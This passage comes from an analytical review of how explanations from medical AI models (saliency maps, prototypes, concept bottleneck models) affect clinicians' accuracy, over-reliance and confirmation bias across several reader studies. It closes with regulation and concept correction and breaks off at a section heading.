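The model was a prototype network like the earlier one for birds, but it estimated an age from similarities to stored picture parts. The display used heat maps and boxes to show the four most important matches, which on average accounted for 80% of the model's reasoning. Researchers seldom check whether such explanations are faithful. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) closely analysed 101 papers in *Deep Prototype Learning* and found only four that did.

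| | Picture only | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

Seeing the prediction reduced participants' error by almost eight days (p = 0.008). Seeing the explanation reduced it by another 1.4 days, but a difference at least this large would be common even if explanations had no effect (p = 0.6). The significance test treated the stages as if different people had taken part in each. A paired comparison using the published changes for the ten participants gives a 95% confidence interval for the explanation's effect from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. The study was therefore too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit. Practice could also account for some of the 1.4 days, because the explanation stage always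 came last.

Results varied widely around the average. Six clinicians did better with explanations and four did worse, with changes ranging from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. Two clinicians improved by 7.1 days, apparently in different ways. One stayed within the model's range for 49% of the pictures at the second stage and 98% at the third, and wrote that seeing where the model was looking had increased their trust. The other agreed with the model on only about a third of the pictures at both stages, and used the explanations as hints about where to look, though they were sometimes "completely off".

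One clinician, who had agreed with the model 97% of the time, relied on it less after seeing explanations. The clinician said they "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped revealing its predictions. Agreement fell to 69%, and the clinician's average error rose by 4.4 days. The model was much more accurate than the clinicians, so an explanation that discouraged someone from using it could easily make their estimates less accurate, even if their doubts about the explanation were reasonable.

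Some of the doubts seem reasonable. One clinician could not understand why explanations referred to fetuses of completely different ages. The design allows this because Nicolson and colleagues let each stored part count towards several age ranges, assuming that fetuses of different ages share useful features. Another found that the highlighted areas often had no relation to the picture being examined. None of the ten clinicians had used heat maps to analyse images before.

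Clinicians who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve (the correlation between this rating and change in error was −0.74). But they gave the rating after the final stage, too late for it to help decide who should see explanations. Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as a clinician's experience or opinion of AI, predicted who would benefit. With only ten clinicians, though, the researchers could easily have missed a moderately useful predictor.

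Nicolson and colleagues also wanted to know whether clinicians followed the model at the right times. One measure, the weight of advice, shows how far a person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = (unaided estimate − later estimate) ÷ (unaided estimate − model's estimate)

If a sonographer first estimates 26 weeks, the model predicts 29 and she changes her estimate to 28, the weight is (26 − 28) ÷ (26 − 29), or 0.67. The average weight was 0.65 with predictions alone and 0.71 with explanations, but the difference was not significant.

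Whether she was right to change her estimate depends on the fetus's true age. If the fetus is 30 weeks old, the model's estimate was closer than her first estimate, so moving towards it counts as appropriate reliance and staying at 26 weeks counts as under-reliance. If the fetus is 25 weeks old, her first estimate was closer, so moving towards the model's counts as over-reliance. Clinicians' reliance was appropriate in 65.8% of cases with predictions alone and 69.2% with explanations (p = 0.3).

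This is the study's closest test of whether explanations help people recognise a bad prediction, and it found no clear effect. Anyone who followed the model every time would also tend to score well on this measure, because the model was probably more accurate than clinicians for most pictures. Its average error was 9.4 days, against 23.5 for unaided clinicians. When clinicians misjudged the model at the third stage, they ignored a better estimate about twice as often as they followed a worse one.

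The explanations also did not significantly change the clinicians' self-reported trust, which, if anything, fell slightly. When asked whether they would be comfortable using machine learning for this task in their own practice, participants gave an average answer of 4.3 out of 5 before the study and 3.5 after it.

### Diagnosing melanoma

The gestational-age study tested pictures of similar cases, and most of its participants' complaints were about that format. Named features might suit clinicians better. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested a CBM that detects features such as thick branched lines or black dots at the edge of the lesion. Its final step counts the features of melanoma and answers "melanoma" if there are at least two, and "nevus" (a harmless mole) otherwise. The explanation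 names the features, outlines where the model found them and gives the model's certainty.

Clinicians again went through three phases: unaided, with the model's diagnosis, and with the diagnosis and explanation. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of a person's accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles. It rose from 66.2% unaided to 72.3% with the diagnosis. Adding the explanation brought it to 73.2%, but this further gain was not significant among the 116 participants (p = 0.34). Without the diagnosis-only phase, the researchers could have reported that explainable AI made clinicians seven percentage points more accurate, even though about six of those points came with the diagnosis alone.

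Saliency maps have produced a similar pattern. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not significant.

The melanoma explanations did raise clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the model's decisions by about 18%, compared with the label-only phase. The model's output showed when it was uncertain, yet clinicians trusted its confident and uncertain predictions about equally (6.95 and 6.96 out of 10). Their trust varied far more with whether they agreed with the diagnosis, averaging 7.55 when they did and 4.8 when they didn't.

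A clinician's disagreement with the model's listed features is also only a weak sign that the diagnosis is wrong. In the unaided phase, clinicians chose features from the same list the model used, and Chanda and colleagues measured how well the choices matched, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). If two people each choose two features and share one, they score 0.5. Pairs of clinicians looking at the same lesion scored 0.28 on average, and clinicians paired with the model scored 0.27. Chanda and colleagues take this as strong alignment between the model and human experts. It also means that a clinician will often disagree with the model's features even when the model finds them as well as a colleague would.

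Many participants did not accept the model's most common explanation for a harmless mole, "melanoma simulator", which means a mole that resembles a melanoma. The model gave this explanation so often because one of the dermatologists who labelled the training pictures had chosen it for most of them.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports a follow-up by the same group with a simpler task. Participants gave a diagnosis without rating their confidence or trust, and they saw only the explanation the model was most confident about. The model was also more accurate, at 86.5% on its test pictures compared with 81% before. Each of the 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 lesions, half of them melanomas, first with the model's diagnosis alone and then, at least two weeks later, with explanations as well.

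This time balanced accuracy rose significantly with the explanations, from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), or one additional correct diagnosis for every 36 lesions. That could matter in a busy clinic, if the effect is real and carries over to ordinary patients. However, everyone saw the same lesions in the same order both times, and the explanations always came second. No group repeated the label-only phase to show how much people improve on a second attempt. The researchers cite evidence that radiologists remember few of the images they have seen, which makes it less likely that participants recognised the lesions. But participants could also have improved because they had grown used to the task or paid more attention the second time.

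The study combined two groups. The 51 dermatologists who took part online improved from 77.8% to 81.0%, and the 25 who took part on site improved from 84.0% to 86.3%. Only the online improvement was significant on its own. The two gains were similar in size, so the lack of significance on site seems to reflect the small number of participants rather than a conflict with the online result.

The headline results of the two melanoma studies differ, but the counts of individual clinicians are remarkably similar:

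| Study | Better with explanation | Worse | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicolson and colleagues, fetal age | 6 of 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2024 | 52 of 116 (45%) | 34 (29%) | 30 (26%) |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2025 | 34 of 76 (45%) | 20 (26%) | 22 (29%) |

These numbers are consistent with a small benefit in both melanoma studies that only the later one detected. People in the "worse" column did not necessarily do worse because of the explanations. Some answers will change whenever people repeat a task, and in the follow-up, a single changed answer moved a dermatologist's score by about six points. Experience does not reliably predict who benefits. In the 2024 study, clinicians with more experience of examining magnified skin images gained slightly more from explanations, but the follow-up found no link between benefit and years in dermatology.

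The 2024 model computed its diagnosis from the features. In the follow-up, the researchers had the model output the diagnosis and the features separately so that they could use pictures without feature labels. Koh and colleagues noted that in models built this way, the listed features play no part in computing the answer. The only significant gain from a concept explanation in these experiments therefore came from a list that may not describe how the model reached its diagnosis.

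Such a list can still help dermatologists, for example by drawing their attention to an irregular streak they had overlooked, whether or not the model used the streak. In that case the list serves as a second opinion about the lesion, but it doesn't give them a reliable way to tell whether the model reached its diagnosis for a bad reason.

### When the model is wrong

None of these accuracy figures shows that explanations help clinicians notice errors. In all three reader studies, the model was more accurate than the people using it, so participants could probably have improved their scores by agreeing with it more often and looking less carefully at the picture. The model for gestational age had an average error of 9.4 days, compared with 14.3 days for clinicians who had its predictions and explanations. The 2024 melanoma model scored 81% on its test pictures, and clinicians scored 73.2%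 with its help. In the follow-up, the figures were 86.5% and 82.7%.

Explanations seem to have made people agree with the model more often. In the 2024 study, agreement rose from 77.1% to 79.5%, a small but significant increase. In the eye-movement part of the follow-up, dermatologists agreed with the model in 85.5% of cases without explanations and 87.4% with them.

To show whether people noticed errors, a study has to report wrong-case accuracy, the share of human decisions that are correct when the model is wrong. In the 2024 study, clinicians agreed with 63% of the model's wrong diagnoses when they saw only the label and with 67.9% when they also saw an explanation. There were only two possible diagnoses, so clinicians who disagreed with a wrong one were correct, and wrong-case accuracy fell from 37% to about 32%. The decline was not significant (p = 0.126), and the confidence interval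 runs from about 1 point better to 11 points worse. The study therefore doesn't prove that explanations did harm, but any benefit was probably very small.

Overall accuracy can hide this, as a rough calculation shows. If the model was wrong about 19% of the time, as it was on its test pictures, explanations would have led clinicians to agree with it on about 2.4 more lesions in every 100, including 1.5 it diagnosed correctly and 0.9 it got wrong. The clinicians' overall accuracy would have risen slightly, but they would have caught fewer of the model's mistakes. A hospital that wants doctors to catch those mistakes might not accept this, particularly if some of the additional ones are missed melanomas.

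The follow-up doesn't report accuracy on cases the model got wrong, but it does report how many times the dermatologists' eyes rested on a point on the screen (fixations). With explanations, they averaged 22.7 fixations when they disagreed with the model's diagnosis and 16.7 when they agreed. The gap was similar without explanations (19.6 and 14.2), so they probably looked more closely at disputed cases anyway. On cases where the model was wrong, Chanda and colleagues found no significant difference in fixations with and without explanations. Eye movements can't show what a person concluded from looking, but these results provide no evidence that explanations prompted more scrutiny of the model's errors.

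Other types of explanation have caused the same problem. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of a prototype network in which explanations made clinicians more confident in both the model's right and wrong predictions. The clinicians' accuracy improved when the model was right and declined when it was wrong. They also describe a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians that found the same effect on accuracy. In that study, more detailed explanations also reduced diagnostic agreement and were harder to understand.

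There is even less evidence from outside medicine. The disappointing result with fraud analysts mentioned earlier was for SHAP scores, not concepts. A concept such as "suspicious billing shipping" might help an analyst more, or it might make a wrong alert more convincing, and we can't tell which from the SHAP result. Bogani and colleagues compared showing people concepts with showing them the label alone, but their participants were lay people.

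## Confirmation bias in reading saliency maps and similar explanations

In the 2024 melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues, clinicians accepted more than 60% of the model's wrong diagnoses, whether or not they saw an explanation. Either automation bias or confirmation bias could cause this, and one radiology case shows how the two differ.

Suppose a radiologist is reading the chest X-ray of a breathless patient who has heart failure. She suspects heart failure, but the software predicts pneumonia, and she changes her report to match. This is automation bias, which means accepting a machine's advice without enough checking. Now suppose she suspects pneumonia from the start. The software also predicts pneumonia, and its heat map highlights a hazy patch at the base of the right lung. She had meant to look again at the size of the heart, but she signs the same wrong report instead. The software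 didn't change her diagnosis, but it gave her a reason to stop looking. This is confirmation bias, which means noticing or interpreting evidence in a way that favours what one already believes.

Health Education England uses "confirmation bias" to mean uncritically accepting AI output that agrees with a clinician's intuition, and "rejection bias" to mean dismissing output that contradicts it without due consideration. In a doctoral thesis, *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, Rosenbacke (2025) names three errors that can follow. Chanda's group added a fourth in a reply to one of the thesis papers.

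| Clinician's first view | AI's answer | Clinician's final answer | Name of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | Unchanged | False confirmation |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the AI's answer | False conflict |
| Wrong | Right | Unchanged | True conflict |
| Right | Right | Switches to a wrong answer | True confirmation |

Automation bias produces false conflict errors. Confirmation bias can produce false confirmation errors, and true conflict errors if the clinician dismisses advice she doesn't like.

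### How a plausible map misleads

A heat map doesn't show which property of the bright spot mattered, so the radiologist has to supply one herself. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) discusses a map like hers. The bright area might reflect the haze that a doctor would look for, the outline of the heart, or a texture from the way the machine recorded the image. People tend to assume that the model used the feature they would have used themselves.

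*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* includes an example of a reader supplying the reason for a model's answer. The tool suggests genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. It correctly identified Noonan syndrome in one person, and the map highlighted the eye region. A clinical expert explained that the map emphasised the downward slant of the eyes, a classic sign of the syndrome. The expert may well have been right, but relied on their own knowledge to identify the slant as the reason. The same highlight would have appeared if the model had responded to skin tone around the eyes.

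The radiologist then takes the agreement as evidence that the answer is right. The strength of this evidence depends on how often wrong answers also come with plausible maps. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and its map falls on a medically plausible region for 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. After seeing a plausible map, the radiologist should be 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.16), or 82%, confident in the answer, barely more than the 80% she started with. If only 30% of wrong answers came with a plausible map, she could be 92% confident. She can't tell from a single map how often the model's wrong answers come with plausible ones.

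Researchers can make the same mistake when they evaluate explanations. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) had six neurosurgeons rate heat maps of brain tumours by how closely the highlighted areas matched their clinical judgement. The paper rightly calls this plausibility. A map that always covers the tumour would score well even on scans where the model gets the tumour's grade wrong. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, warns of an "illusion of interpretability" when maps happen to fit clinical intuition.

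Some saliency maps would look sensible almost regardless of what the model had learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the maps at each step. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change drastically. Maps made from plain gradients did change, as did those from Grad-CAM, a common method that draws coarser maps from a late layer. But maps from guided backpropagation, which filters out negative signals on the way back to the pixels, barely changed when the upper layers were random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without training. On a chest X-ray, outlines would include the heart and any dense patch in the lung, so a doctor would find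 such a map plausible whether the prediction was right or wrong.

Passing this test shows that a map depends on the trained network, but people may still misread the map. Kim and colleagues, who introduced TCAV, tested this with 50 lay people recruited online. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. They varied how many captions were wrong to make a network depend more on the picture or more on the caption, then checked which mattered more by removing the captions. Participants looked at saliency maps and rated how much the picture and the caption each mattered to the network. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Participants weren't shown TCAV scores, so the experiment doesn't show that people would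 have understood those any better.

### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Most experiments with clinicians measure how much wrong advice misleads them and whether an explanation reduces the effect. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of lung cancer detection, researchers manipulated the AI's output so that it labeled eight cancer-free X-rays abnormal. Radiologists made the same mistake 51.4% of the time without AI and 86.0% of the time when shown the false result. Adding a box around the suspicious region lowered the figure to 80.5%, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.19), and the confidence intervals are very wide.

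In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) collected 2,760 decisions from 92 radiologists. Each radiologist looked at 15 mammogram examinations and scored both breasts on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers wrote the 30 suggestions, making eight wrong by one or two points, and a senior radiologist drew the heat maps, but participants believed that a real AI was helping them. Participants were right in 78% of decisions when the suggestion was right and in 28% when it was wrong. Their errors tended to match the suggestion's in size and direction.

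One group saw only the suggestions, another could also open the heat map, and a third could open both the heat map and a chart of case attributes. The groups' errors did not differ significantly. This is limited evidence against explanations, because the researchers divided the 92 radiologists among seven groups of about 13, and four of those groups belonged to a parallel experiment on attitudes to AI. The drop from 78% to 28% probably overstates the effect of bad advice, because the breasts with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read, and no group read them without those suggestions.

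Jabbour and colleagues ran a much larger randomised study, which Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes. The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital inpatients in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. On two cases without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. They then saw six cases with AI predictions, three of which came from deliberately biased models. A randomly chosen half of the participants also received explanations based on the image. The table gives the change from 73.0%, in percentage points:

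| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Explanations may have helped somewhat, but clinicians who had them still did clearly worse than clinicians with no AI.

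*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) tested whether clinicians consult explanations when they need them. Nineteen intensive care physicians wore eye-tracking glasses in a simulated ward with a mannequin and a bedside nurse. They chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw an AI recommendation with four explanations, and could then change the doses. Some recommendations were deliberately unsafe. The physicians' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe scenarios and 704 times in safe ones (p = 0.002), mostly because they looked more at the recommendation itself.

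For the explanations, the averages were 94 and 75. Nagendran and colleagues do not consider this an appreciable difference, and they say the study was too small to detect one. The increase was 25%, compared with 37% for the whole screen, so the results don't rule out that physicians looked harder at the explanations when the advice was unsafe. How useful physicians rated an explanation did not correlate with how much they had looked at it, which is a reason to be wary of questionnaires. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* also found that unsafe advice drew more attention but explanations did not. Physicians in that simulation stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, but did not stop every unsafe one.

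More detail doesn't seem to help either. Ud Din and colleagues describe a breast cancer study in which Rezaeian and colleagues gave 28 clinicians increasingly elaborate AI support, starting with confidence scores, then maps locating the tumour, then improved maps with confidence scores. Diagnostic accuracy was lower with the elaborate versions than with the plain AI output, and clinicians' trust did not change significantly.

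The study of 35 neurosurgeons mentioned earlier makes it less convincing to blame all this on bad maps. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked each surgeon to grade tumours on 25 brain scans. In a preprint, Jin and Fatehi report that they had compared 16 explanation methods for truthfulness and picked SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from many slightly altered copies of a picture. Even so, surgeons did not do significantly better with the map than with the prediction alone. With the prediction, they were almost as accurate as the model (88.0%), so they had little room to improve unless they could pick out its mistakes. According to Ud Din and colleagues, 31% of the decisions that surgeons changed after seeing the map got worse.

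These studies show over-reliance, or at least that explanations did little to prevent it. They don't measure confirmation bias, because they don't compare how clinicians treat advice that matches their first opinion and advice that contradicts it. The mammography and respiratory failure studies didn't record most of the relevant first opinions.

### Direct tests of confirmation bias

In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) showed mental health professionals and psychology students written cases and recommendations from a mock AI. Participants trusted and accepted the recommendations more when these matched their own diagnosis, and those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that didn't. This result doesn't by itself prove irrationality, since someone who has good reasons for a diagnosis also has good reasons to doubt a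 machine that disagrees.

A test in pathology is closer to the radiologist's situation. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Pathologists do this by eye in routine work and often disagree. Each expert judged 20 images alone, then judged them again at least two weeks later with estimates from a real AI model. The model marked the cells it had detected and showed the tumour cell and the normal cell it had classified with the highest confidence. In each round, experts judged half of the images against a ten-second timer.

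Rosbach and colleagues looked at cases where the expert's final estimate was wrong and the expert and the AI had erred in the same direction. Each extra point between the expert's first estimate and the AI's went with an extra 0.61 points between the AI's estimate and the expert's final one. This pattern could reflect confirmation bias, but a person who treats all advice alike would also produce it. Suppose a pathologist always moves 39% of the way towards the AI's estimate. If her first estimate is 40% and the AI's is 50%, she ends up 6.1 points from the AI's. If the AI's estimate is 70%, she ends up 18.3 points away.

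Rosbach and colleagues recognise this and add a second analysis. They estimated how much weight experts gave to their own first estimate and to the AI's, separately for AI estimates within 15 points of the expert's and for more distant ones:

| | AI estimate close to the expert's | AI estimate further away |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judgements | 78 | 139 |
| Weight on own first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
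| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

When the AI nearly agreed with them, experts gave it more weight and were more confident, although their estimates were wrong in all of these cases. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the AI triggered confirmation bias.

The analysis includes only wrong final estimates, which weakens this conclusion. When the AI's estimate was correct but far from the expert's, experts who followed it ended up correct and were excluded, while those who ignored it were included. This lowers the apparent weight of distant advice. In the "close" group, the AI always had to be wrong, so experts who followed it were included and some of those who moved away from it were excluded, which raises the apparent weight of close advice. This selection could produce at least part of the difference in the table without any confirmation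 bias. An analysis that also included correct final estimates would be more convincing.

Unexpectedly, experts relied on the AI more under time pressure (0.55 against 0.49 on a scale where 1 means adopting its estimate, p = 0.005), but their reliance was slightly less linked to their first opinion. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that people in a hurry follow the AI whether or not it agrees with them, so automation bias outweighs confirmation bias.

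In Rosenbacke's own experiment, eleven physicians diagnosed recurrent ear infections in children, first alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, then with an explanation added, talking through their reasoning as they went. They made 330 diagnoses. False confirmation accounted for more than two-thirds of the errors, and physicians in these cases appeared to trust both the AI and the explanation blindly. But a physician who starts out wrong and stays wrong might have done so without any AI. The experiment had no group that took a second look at the same cases without AI, so it can't show that the confirmation did harm.

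None of these tests compares people who saw an explanation with people who saw only the AI's answer, so they can't show whether explanations make confirmation bias worse. The best evidence comes from observing and interviewing people. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviews a study in which physicians and pharmacists made prescribing decisions in cancer care. Some skipped the explanations, and some used them only to confirm a judgement they had already made. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study by Wysocki and colleagues in which participants decided whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. Participants used the explanations to justify their first decision, but did not abandon it when the explanations contradicted it. The account of the radiologist and her heat map is therefore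 plausible and has some support, but nobody has yet measured how often this happens.

### Can named concepts prevent this?

Concept explanations have a clear advantage over saliency maps here because they name a feature, such as a blue-white veil, that a dermatologist can look for in the mole. When a saliency map only highlights a patch, she can think of almost any reason for the highlight.

In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), ten radiologists used a simulated AI to help judge how far lung cancers had spread. They rated concept explanations useful for confirming or challenging its advice, but they said the same of explanations that scored input features. The ratings don't show whether the advice the radiologists challenged was wrong.

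A list of concepts can also reassure an expert who already suspects the diagnosis. For example, a dermatologist who suspects melanoma might read "veil" and "irregular streaks", look at a bluish smudge and count it as a veil. The definitions leave room for this, since pairs of clinicians looking at the same lesion agreed on few of its features in the study by Chanda and colleagues. Even if the veil is there, she still doesn't know whether the model used it or whether the diagnosis is right. The earlier estimate for ReCAP's knee X-rays suggested that most wrong grades came with a list containing no wrong concepts.

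In a more optimistic review, Ud Din and colleagues write that concept-based methods support well-calibrated diagnosis without the complacency that saliency maps encourage. They cite two concept studies for this, Bashir and colleagues' survey of fetal scans and Storås and colleagues' questionnaire for five gastroenterologists, but neither measured whether doctors caught errors. The review also includes the prototype study mentioned earlier, by Gallée and colleagues, in which explanations that included concept scores made clinicians more confident in wrong predictions too.

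Rosenbacke found a similar problem in the melanoma data. In 4,512 diagnoses by 109 of the clinicians, AI support led to new false conflict errors, which cancelled most of the gains from clinicians correcting their own mistakes. The most experienced clinicians were affected more. In their reply, Chanda's group reported that in 3.9% of cases the clinician and the AI were both right but the clinician then switched to a wrong diagnosis, possibly because the explanation looked unrealistic. Clinicians may therefore abandon a correct diagnosis when the explanation seems implausible, as well as keep a wrong one when it seems plausible.

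Experts have to read a concept explanation before they can check it against the image, and they may not make the effort. The case attributes in the mammography experiment were close to a concept explanation. A bar chart showed how much properties such as the shape, margin and density of a mass counted towards the suggestion. Radiologists opened the heat map in 83% of the cases where they had one, but looked at the attributes for more than two seconds in only 9%. The chart appeared only when they moved the mouse over an information field and closed itself after ten seconds, so a better layout would probably have attracted more readers.

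### Countermeasures

The simplest countermeasure is to have clinicians record a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Older research on computer-aided detection, summarised by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, gives this some support. A poor detection system made radiologists worse at reading mammograms when they could see its marks from the start, and the risk of misuse was lower when they read the image first.

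If clinicians decide before seeing the AI's answer, it can't influence their opinion, so agreement between the two is real evidence. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, and the clinician is wrong in 25% of cases and the model in 15%. If their errors are unrelated, they agree in 67.5% of cases, and only 5.6% of those shared answers are wrong. But difficult cases tend to be difficult for everyone. If both are wrong in 10% of cases, they agree in 80%, and 12.5% of the shared answers are wrong, which is barely better than the model's 15% error rate alone. Deciding first cannot prevent these shared errors. The physicians in Rosenbacke's experiment all decided first, and false confirmation was still their most common error. Some also kept a wrong first diagnosis when the AI was right, which Rosenbacke attributes to commitment bias.

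Another approach is to make people consider the case against the answer. Ud Din and colleagues found that only six of 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong AI advice. Two of the six reported a benefit, and both used unusual designs by Cabitza and colleagues. In the "judicial" design, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis instead of a single prediction. Their accuracy improved, and their trust better matched the reliability of the advice. In the other design, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of a heat map laid over the AI's answer. Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, and specialists benefited most clearly.

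These studies and their gains are small, but the idea fits the problem. The radiologist who has settled on pneumonia would see the signs of heart failure on the same screen, without having to look for them. A concept model could show such evidence fairly easily, since it already scores concepts that count against its answer. In the mole example, it would display a typical pigment network as prominently as a veil. None of the studies described here tested such a display with clinicians.

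Warnings about AI error have had mixed results. In the parallel mammography experiment, some radiologists first watched a video about the pitfalls of medical AI, its benefits, or both. Their diagnostic errors did not differ significantly from those of radiologists who watched no video. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) reports that warnings reduced the bias people picked up from AI, but its participants were not experts and the medical task was simulated.

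Hospitals could also ask a second doctor. *AI and XAI second opinion* discusses a proposal by Kempt and Nagel to let an AI give the second opinion and to involve another person only when it differs significantly from the first doctor's. Under this rule, nobody would review the cases in which the AI agrees with a doctor's mistake. Checking a random sample of the cases where they agree would catch some of these mistakes with less work than checking them all. Consulting a colleague does not guarantee a safe decision either. In the intensive care simulation, a minority of physicians followed an unsafe recommendation after a colleague spoke in favor of it.

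### What US regulators assume

US law relies on clinicians to check the basis of software's advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration's 2022 guidance on applying these conditions acknowledged automation bias and noted that urgent decisions leave less time to consider other information. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026, but this did not remove the requirement for independent review, which is in the statute.

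The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so a mole classifier or mammography tool is a regulated device however good its explanations are. The assumption matters most for software that works from patient records. Most of the experiments above used images, so they are only indirect evidence about it. They do suggest that giving clinicians the means to review advice is not enough. Radiologists mostly left the case attributes unopened, and biased models still misled Jabbour and colleagues' participants when they saw an explanation. A regulator who wants evidence of independent review could ask developers to show that clinicians reject wrong recommendations more often when they can see the basis for them.

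## Correcting the concepts of a single case

The clinicians in the reader studies could look at an explanation but not change it. With a concept bottleneck model (CBM), a dermatologist can also correct a concept value. This may change the diagnosis for that patient, but it does not change the model.

A correction improves the diagnosis only if the expert picks a value that is wrong and replaces it with the right one, and the model then responds usefully. Most research has tested only the model's response, with a computer supplying the true values.

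### Corrections without a person

Koh and colleagues tested oracle corrections of this kind on their knee X-rays. A program corrected the ten clinical concepts in a fixed order that the researchers had worked out on separate X-rays. Correcting just two concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

On the bird photographs, the program corrected related attributes together, because a person can determine a wing's colour in one look. Accuracy again rose substantially, but only after the program had corrected several groups. It chose the groups in random order, so many of the corrections probably did little to distinguish the bird's species from similar ones.

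How much corrections improve a model's accuracy depends on how its developers trained it. Koh and colleagues trained the final step of some models on true concept values and the final step of others on the concept detector's predictions. The models trained on true values graded X-rays slightly less accurately before any corrections but more accurately once all ten concepts were corrected, because the final step then received the kind of input it was trained on. A developer who picks the model with the best uncorrected accuracy may therefore pick one that gains less from an expert's corrections.

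Two other results were less favorable to correction. Koh and colleagues trained one model to prioritize the grade far above the concepts, and supplying the true concept values slightly increased its error, probably because of leakage. When they replaced the small neural network in the final step with a weighted sum, accuracy before correction was similar but corrections helped less, and they could not explain why. Trying corrections on a model is therefore the only way to know whether they help it.

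Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic, because the program never misidentifies a concept and treats all birds of a species as having the same attributes. They are more hopeful about the X-rays. The "true" concept values there came mostly from one radiologist, and similar networks had performed about as well as individual radiologists, so they suggest that a radiologist working with a CBM might outperform either alone, but say that showing this would take more careful studies with people.

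A more recent simulation shows how much the benefit can vary between tasks. Ma and Gilhuijs (2026), in *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, trained CBMs to recognise cancer in mammograms and lung scans, using concept labels for only 10% of the patients. They then replaced every wrong concept value with the true one. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen malignant case higher than a randomly chosen benign one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect model).

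| Task | AUC for detecting concepts | AUC for diagnosis | After oracle correction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast masses | 0.741 | 0.825 | 0.836 | 0.011 |
| Breast calcifications | 0.787 | 0.767 | 0.801 | 0.034 |
| Lung nodules | 0.642 | 0.764 | 0.903 | 0.139 |

For breast masses, an expert who corrected every wrong concept would have raised the AUC by only 0.011. The lung result is far better, probably in part because the model was worst at detecting the lung concepts, which left more to correct. Another reason is that radiologists' ratings supplied both the lung concepts and the malignancy labels, so the true concepts may predict those labels better than they would predict a biopsy result.

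Ma and Gilhuijs acknowledge that their procedure assumes someone already knows which concepts are wrong. This is a strong assumption, because clinicians often disagree about which features a lesion shows. Even a careful dermatologist will sometimes "correct" a value that already matches the dataset's label.

### Twelve doctors and ten skin images

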